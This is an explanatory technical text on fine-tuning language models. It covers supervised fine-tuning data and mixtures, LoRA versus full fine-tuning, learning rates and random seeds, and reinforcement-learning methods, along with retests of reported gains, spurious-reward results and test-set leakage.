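The loss measures how improbable the model finds the desired output. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens, it is

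$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an output probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the loss falls by 0.01 nats, the model gives the correct tokens about 1% more probability on average. Teams also calculate the loss on examples they keep out of training, called the validation loss.

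### Collecting and filtering examples

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data and code behind its models, so outsiders can follow its decisions. Its Tülu 3 recipe (2024) supplied many of the prompts for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The smaller of the two reasoning models, with 7 billion parameters, learned from about 2.27 million examples, which the team prepared in four steps:

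1. Gather prompts from public collections and have other models write reasoning and answers. For programming problems, Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers each, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.
2. Remove examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other AI developers.
3. Train small trial models to decide which sources to include.
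4. Remove examples that overlap with the test questions. The rule looks for test questions in which at least half of the eight-token sequences also appear in a training example.

Software can do most of this, but some of the filtering depended on taste. The team removed requests that made no sense for a text model, such as requests for pictures, and reduced the number of greetings. It judged the effect using questions it had written for a "vibe test".

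A company with one task can build a smaller and more consistent set. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. For each example, a model drafted an output, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised the draft until it passed. This removes contradictory examples, but it teaches the fine-tuned model to satisfy that evaluator, so a good score from the same evaluator is not independent evidence.

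### Choosing the mixture

To decide what to include, the Olmo 3 team trained one model on a base set of 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained others on the base set plus up to 100,000 examples from one further source. In two more trials it replaced the programming examples in the base set. The average covers nine tests, three of which appear separately here:

| Training data | Average | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
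|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 39.2 | 35.7 | 74.6 | 35.4 |
| Plus many languages (Aya) | 41.9 | 39.6 | 74.0 | 30.5 |
| Plus conversations with real users | 44.2 | 48.8 | 74.0 | 28.7 |
| Plus precise instructions | 45.9 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 25.0 |
| Plus safety examples | 40.9 | 40.9 | 74.2 | 31.7 |
| Plus checked answers from SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 39.6 |
| Programming examples from Nemotron instead | 34.5 | 26.6 | 74.4 | 22.6 |
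| Ai2's own Python examples instead | 36.9 | 29.4 | 72.1 | 30.5 |

Fine-tuning on the precise instructions nearly doubled the instruction-following score but cut the programming score by 10 points. Nobody could have predicted either number from the data, so teams still run such trials.

The team found that each source generally helped on at least one test, and put at least part of every source into the final mixture. This is a weak criterion, because a useless dataset that was equally likely to raise or lower each of nine scores would raise at least one of them 511 times out of 512. The final mixture includes 113,777 Nemotron examples, even though the Nemotron examples lowered eight of the nine scores. Adding examples can have a different effect from swapping them in, so including them may have been right, but these trials don't support that decision.

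*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more systematic method. The method is to train on five amounts of data from each source while holding the others fixed, then fit a curve that predicts validation loss. With nine sources, this takes 37 training runs, counting the shared starting mixture once. The team would still have to check that task scores improve too, because the curves only predict loss.

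Later Ai2 work has mostly reused the recipe. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applied it to a model with a different internal design, keeping the same data for the non-reasoning stage and adding examples of tool use to the reasoning stage. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with copies saved throughout training, so that researchers can start from any of them and try a different recipe. Lambert, the lead author of Tülu 3, said in his talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that the open literature on post-training has "a lot of empty space".

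When fine-tuning for a specific task, more examples usually help, and a team can estimate by how much. LIMA found that 1,000 carefully prepared examples beat 52,000 worse ones, but that result concerned style.

### Estimating the gain from more data

Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning loss follows a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$L(D) = \frac{C}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $C$ depends on the model, $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as data is added, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes. They also found that increasing the model's size lowers the loss much faster than adding data does.

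O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect of more training data on three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Increasing the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the validation loss by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task, and model size made little difference. If $E$ were zero, $\beta$ would be about 0.20 for leasing and 0.08 for security, and doubling the data again would lower the loss by about 13% and 5%. The real gains would be smaller because $E$ is not zero. A team can make the same estimate before paying for more labels by training once on a third of its examples and once on all of them.

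Existing scaling laws for search models assume that training uses each example only once, so they cannot predict when repetition starts to do harm, according to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026). They also predict loss, which can fall without users noticing a difference.

### Full training or LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each original matrix $W$:

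$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, 0.78% as many as in the full matrix. $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

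LoRA mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient and several running averages for every weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) reports that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. One server can also hold many LoRA adapters (the pairs of small matrices) and apply a different one for each customer.

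The saving in computation is smaller. For an $N$ by $N$ matrix, each token costs full fine-tuning $N^2$ multiplications to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back and $N^2$ to work out the gradient for $W$. LoRA skips the last of these and adds $6Nr$ for its own matrices, so its share of the full cost is

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

With $N = 4{,}096$, that is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256.

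### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Earlier studies disagreed about whether LoRA gives worse results than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and finding the best learning rate separately for each. On two public datasets, one of them Tülu 3's, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at nearly the same pace. LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning under two conditions.

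One requirement is that LoRA cover all the layers. A language model contains attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, and larger MLP matrices, which process each token separately. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many people followed it. In the new tests, adapting only the attention matrices was clearly worse than adapting only the MLP matrices, even when both versions trained about 250 million weights. Adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone, although the QLoRA paper, which introduced a memory-saving version of LoRA, had reported a benefit from adapting both.

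The other condition is that the adapter must be large enough to hold the information in the data. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve as full fine-tuning for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-16 adapter on all layers has about 44 million weights, enough for roughly 88 million tokens. A company's 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each total 5 million tokens, well within that limit, whereas 2.27 million such examples would total 2.27 billion, far above it. This is a rough guide, since useful learning takes less capacity than memorising, and Thinking Machines says it cannot yet forecast the limit accurately.

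O'Neill and colleagues' results broadly agree. In 72 matched comparisons, LoRA never reached a lower validation loss than full fine-tuning, but it typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On the customers' own tasks, LoRA scored as well or better. The LoRA adapters improved as rank increased to about 64. Compared with rank 64, rank 32 used half the weights and was at most 0.003 nats worse, and rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse.

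The form of the output may matter too. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to judge whether prompts were safe. When a model wrote only its verdict, LoRA scored 78.7 and full fine-tuning 81.3 with the most training data. When the model also wrote its reasons, they scored 82.7 and 82.6. The adapter's limited capacity cannot explain LoRA's lower score on bare verdicts, because a bare verdict contains less information than a verdict with reasons. A team that wants a simple classifier should therefore test both methods or add reasons to its examples.

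### The learning rate

The learning rate is the setting most likely to ruin a fine-tune. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with LoRA, updating the weights after every 16 examples. The model scored 20.0% at a learning rate of 0.0002, 11.2% at a tenth of that rate and 1.5% at ten times that rate.

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times that for full fine-tuning. For runs of fewer than about 100 updates, the ratio seemed to be nearer 15. LoRA's $B$ matrix starts at zero, so the adapter has little effect at first, and a short run has less time to make up for this. Nobody has a satisfactory explanation for the ratio. The most natural derivation gives a ratio that changes with the model's width, but the measured ratio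 doesn't.

O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and that the best full fine-tuning rate was about 0.00003. The resulting ratio of 33 doesn't necessarily conflict with an estimate of 10, because they tested rates about a factor of three apart, so a true ratio of 15 or 20 could show up as either. They describe the ratio as poorly determined. The rates themselves are more useful. Using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each one. The same rate also worked on a larger Qwen3 model with a different design, which they hadn't used to derive the rule.

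Recent recipes for full fine-tuning also cluster around a learning rate of 0.00003. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used it, as did *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran Ai2's recipe on a model with 1 billion parameters. Some of this agreement may be habit, since Mellum2's developers used the same rate with Muon, a different method of updating the weights. O'Neill and colleagues found that Muon's best rate was about a third of the usual one.

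A team that copies a LoRA learning rate must copy $\alpha$ as well. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best rate should change with the rank. When $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, their result for a model of a given width amounts to

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ stays at 32, as in Thinking Machines' and O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank. If $\alpha$ equals the rank, as it does in some software, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. The derivation assumes a simplified training method and a single adapted layer, but experiments on language and image models followed the same pattern.

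Chen and colleagues also found a way to choose the learning rate for full fine-tuning with less compute. If $B$ starts at random values, $A$ starts at zero, and $\alpha$ equals the rank, the best learning rate for LoRA is also the best for full fine-tuning. A team can then search for the rate with LoRA and run full fine-tuning only once.

### Do improved versions of LoRA help?

Researchers have proposed many modified versions of LoRA, often reporting large gains. The DoRA paper, for instance, reported a 37.2% improvement on common-sense questions. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on such methods and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. Only one had tuned it together with the batch size (the number of examples per update) and the rank.

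They then tuned the learning rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best mathematics scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. The gaps between LoRA and four of the variants stayed below 2 points on larger models, up to Llama-2-13B.

Their results for Gemma-3-1B show how a false lead can arise. PiSSA is a variant that starts $A$ and $B$ from the main components of the original weights. With 64 examples per update, the scores in per cent were:

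| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Best of all rates tried | 20.5 | 20.7 |

Testing only the lowest of these learning rates would make PiSSA look 50% better than LoRA, though LoRA would do much better at 0.0011. The two methods' best scores differ by less than the variation between repeated runs. PiSSA needs a lower rate because the loss curves about ten times more sharply at its starting point than at LoRA's, so smaller steps are enough to overshoot.

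*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that several variants beat ordinary LoRA at low learning rates, but that their lead shrank as ordinary LoRA approached its best performance. A few variants may have real advantages. The LoRA-One paper reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates, and some variants may do less damage to the model's other abilities. But for most teams, tuning ordinary LoRA's learning rate is a better use of time than trying variants.

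### Batch size and number of passes

For a fixed amount of data, smaller batches mean more updates and usually a lower loss. In Thinking Machines' test on 10,000 reasoning examples, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

Studies differ on whether a larger batch needs a higher learning rate. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate on Gemma rose more than fivefold when they increased the batch size from 16 to 128 examples. O'Neill and colleagues found that an eightfold increase in batch size raised the best rate by a factor of about 1.6 on smaller Qwen models and not at all on Llama models. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A team that changes its batch size should test the learning rate again.

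The number of passes through the data, or epochs, is easier to choose. In every experiment O'Neill and colleagues ran with 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum within about two passes. By eight passes, it was 40% to 120% above that minimum on the harder tasks. For the same amount of training, using 10,000 examples instead of repeating 5,000 twice as often lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 for two passes to avoid overfitting, while the Mellum2 and Frontis-MA1 recipes used three.

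Lowering the learning rate gradually towards zero during training also helps. At a learning rate of 0.001, this beat a constant rate in all six of O'Neill and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.045 nats on average.

### When to trust the loss

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether lower validation loss goes with better answers in 220 fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models, using GPT-5.5 to mark outputs by each customer's criteria. Among runs with the same model, dataset and training method, those with lower loss generally had better marks. The rank correlation was between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a better mark. A team can therefore use the loss to choose a learning rate.

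Loss is a poor guide for choosing between model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but scored worse.

Validation loss can also mislead about when to stop training. It rose after two passes through the data, but task scores held steady or improved through eight. One likely reason is that the loss penalizes confident mistakes. If the probability of a correct token falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, although the model would probably have picked another token in both cases. The task scores alone don't make eight passes a good choice, because models trained for longer often got worse at following other instructions.

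Ai2's Olmo 3 team trained models at several learning rates, compared them on its test suite and then put informal questions to the best candidates. It didn't rely on the loss for its final choice. The final reasoning model from this stage is a weighted average of the weights from two runs with different learning rates. Another team following the same steps might well pick a different model.

### Differences between random seeds

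A random seed is the number from which software generates its random choices, such as the starting values of $A$ and the order of the examples. Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, hundreds of times on each of four tasks and changed only the seeds. The scores varied so much that the best runs scored substantially higher than earlier papers had reported for the same model. The starting values and the order of the examples contributed about equally to this variation.

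Newer studies still find large differences between seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on the most variable task had a standard deviation of about 4 points over five seeds (a variance of 18.2). The study found no seed that was better in general, including the popular 42, whereas Dodge and colleagues had found some starting values that did well on all their tasks. Behaviour also varies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed, after otherwise identical training.

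Most papers' error bars reflect the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one LoRA recipe with new seeds and found about twice as much variation from training as from the choice of questions.

Suppose changing the random seed moves scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team trains once on each of two equally good datasets, one will beat the other by at least 3 points about 29% of the time. If the team averages three runs on each, that falls to about 7%, and with five runs to about 2%. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because training large models is expensive. Many published claims about which data or method works better may therefore be due to chance, particularly when the reported gain is only a point or two.

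### Common faults and their likely causes

| What the team sees | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The validation loss ends far above its lowest point, or answers never stop | Learning rate too high | A third of the rate, falling towards zero |
| The loss falls slowly from the start | A full fine-tuning rate used for LoRA, or adapters only on attention matrices | Ten times the rate, and adapters on all layers |
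| LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning, then falls behind | Rank too low for the amount of data | A higher rank |
| The validation loss rises after two passes | Too much repetition | New examples, and a test of the task itself |
| Under LoRA, the loss rises on one group of examples | Labels on which people disagree | A second look at those labels |
| The model makes malformed tool calls | Several formats in the training data | One format throughout |
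| The model says another company made it | Unfiltered answers from that company's model | A search for the company's name in the data |
| Scores jump on a public test but users notice nothing | Test questions in the training data | A check for overlapping text |
| Good answers from a stronger model lower the score | Nothing left to gain from imitation | A different kind of training |
| A gain disappears when the team trains again | Random seed | Three to five runs of each version |

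The evidence for the first row is particularly clear. In O'Neill and colleagues' main LoRA experiments, every run whose loss ended well above its lowest point used the highest learning rate, 0.003. Llama-3.1-8B finished worse than the untrained model in all 16 runs at that rate.

Disputed labels are harder to spot, because the average loss may still be falling. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual examples and found that under LoRA it rose on examples where human labellers had disagreed. Under full fine-tuning the loss fell on those examples too, so tracking it would not reveal the disputed labels.

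Olmo 3 reached a point where imitation stopped helping. Further supervised training on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The team got better results by pairing each of Qwen's answers with a worse one from a much smaller model and training Olmo 3 to prefer Qwen's.

If none of these causes explains a habit the model has picked up, the source may be a small group of examples. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. The examples came from a later training stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and Goodfire could do this work only because Ai2 had published the data. A team that keeps its own examples and records where each came from can at least search them for the habit.

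## Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning needs only a way to score outputs, so training can continue when nobody has better examples for the model to imitate. It works best where software can check the result, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. It takes a lot of computing power, and researchers still disagree about why some of its gains occur.

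### How the training loop works

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The updated model then writes the next set of answers. An older method, PPO, also trains a second model to estimate how good an answer to expect. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this second model is typically as large as the first. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, saves that expense by using the group's average reward instead. If the $G$ answers in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

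$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails.

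Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a faulty step in an answer that happens to end correctly also becomes more likely. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch of answers can move the model. With the common limit of 20%, training stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, or from 0.01 to 0.012.

Preference methods such as DPO work from pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked one as better. The model does not write new answers during training, and no separate model has to score them. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explain, training directly minimises a loss on each pair:

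$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$ than the frozen copy does, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from that copy. DPO is simpler and takes less compute than GRPO, and it suits qualities that software cannot check, such as tone. But the pairs are fixed, so they may not include the mistakes the model makes as it changes.

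### Predicting a long run from a short one

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make the results of reinforcement learning predictable. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy $R$ as a function of computing $C$:

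$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 60%, a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 4,000 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.7. It reaches 45% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 8,000, 57% after 16,000 and 59% after 32,000. A team could use such a curve to decide when to stop training.

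The curve also separates methods that learn faster from those that end up better. In small tests, a method with a low ceiling can look like the winner because it improves sooner. Khatri and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A loss (CISPO or GSPO) that treats large probability changes differently | Much higher ceiling |
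| Dropping problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| More problems in each batch | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling; passed the small model with a sixth of its training compute |
| Writing new answers while the weights are being updated | Mainly faster |
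| Other ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems | Little difference |

Numerical precision matters because one program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO depends on the ratio of such probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort its updates.

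The division into ceiling and speed is less firm than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most runs reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Returning to the older loss, for example, lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. The more precise arithmetic no longer made much difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. So a choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may do little for a good one. The ceilings from the first tests are also extrapolations, because those tests ran for only about 4,000 GPU-hours, beyond which the basic recipe became unstable.

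In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted accuracy up to 100,000. The predicted accuracy ceiling was 0.645, and repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02. For the larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000.

This is progress, but these forecasts needed between a third and a half of the final run's compute, while OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 needed about 0.1%. Accuracy was also levelling off by the halfway point, which makes the second half easier to predict. The forecast also depends heavily on the type of curve used. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data, it predicted an accuracy ceiling of 100%.

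The curve predicts accuracy on new problems of the kind used in training. With small batches, accuracy on those problems kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stalled, so a team should also track scores on a test that resembles the intended use.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports short-range forecasts but casts doubt on estimates of the ceiling. It points out that the curve usually flattens late, beyond the budgets of most projects. It also tests a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the data with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. They predicted mathematics scores well up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but predicted coding and planning scores less consistently. The two laws imply very different results for a run a hundred times longer, so a good fit early in training is weak evidence about the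 ceiling.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and that this loss predicted the final score better than it predicted the score just before reinforcement learning. A low score before reinforcement learning is therefore not a good reason to reject a model. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in the amount of compute, so a team could estimate them from smaller runs.

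### How reported gains shrank on retesting

Few academic groups can afford 100,000 GPU-hours. Many published smaller recipes in early 2025, often with large reported gains. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested the resulting models again under the same conditions. They averaged ten runs on small benchmarks such as the yearly AIME tests and three runs on larger ones such as MATH-500. Some of the results, in per cent:

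| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
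| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Alibaba's own chat version | Several kinds | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The first four rows concern a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% over this model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. They judged that, of the models trained from it with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks.

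Much of the confusion came from noise. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation across runs of the same model was mostly 3 to 7 points, so a single lucky run could look like a real improvement. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Several of the original papers had also compared their results with ones obtained using different sampling settings or answer-marking software.

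Reinforcement learning did help models that had only been pretrained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, though it still scored below the version that Alibaba had post-trained itself. Its large gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the older problems. That is plausible for LIMR and Oat-Zero. They say the same about FastCuRL, but overfitting is less plausible there because it gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points based on the run-to-run variation in their results. Both conclusions are uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

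The study also found that supervised fine-tuning gave larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.7% for the best version trained by reinforcement learning. But OpenThinker was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning used only the small model's own attempts. The result supports supervised fine-tuning for anyone who can copy a stronger model. It is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do for the strongest models, which have no better model to imitate, or with budgets like those of Khatri and colleagues.

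### Gains from random rewards

A stranger result appeared in June 2025. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with increasingly useless ones. After 300 steps, its MATH-500 score had risen from 49.4% by these amounts:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
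| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain. With random rewards, the scores of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell. OLMo improved substantially only with correct rewards. Many papers of the time had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, so the gains they reported might have had little to do with the methods.

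Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to this model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, and the others 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so the increase in code explains only part of the gain.

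A prompt could achieve much of the same improvement. Beginning every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points without any training, but it lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version by 22 points.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before any further training, 15 points more than the starting figure in *Spurious Rewards*. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21 points to about 6, and the gain from correct rewards from 29 to about 14. These figures are rough because the two groups used different prompts and settings. But they suggest that much of the training taught the model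 to cope with the test format, a problem that a better prompt could have fixed.

### Had the test questions leaked?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen had been trained on MATH-500 questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose questions appeared after Qwen's release, Qwen reproduced none of the endings.

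This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data. Wu and colleagues tested whether the leak caused the gains, using newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this explanation, since correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended.

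*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested directly for memorization and found that training with wrong rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at completing truncated test questions. The effect was weaker in the newer Qwen3-8B and absent in Llama and OLMo.

But a leak may not explain all of the gains from random rewards. Long chains of arithmetic differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, so random rewards might fail on them for other reasons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also reported gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run collapsed. This is weaker evidence against the leak explanation than they suggest, because they acknowledge signs of leaked MATH-500 questions in both the original Llama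 and its teacher. Their stronger evidence is that a smaller Qwen-Math model gained less, even though it had probably seen the questions too.

### What could make random rewards work

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. Without it, the updates would be expected to cancel out, because the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 to reach the 20% limit, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Less likely tokens do reach the limit. Training could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen-Math includes writing code. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they give this as the main explanation and say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

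Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its influence was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary updates. Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping had varied widely, some improving and others getting worse by chance. Clipping may therefore matter less than chance variation between runs.

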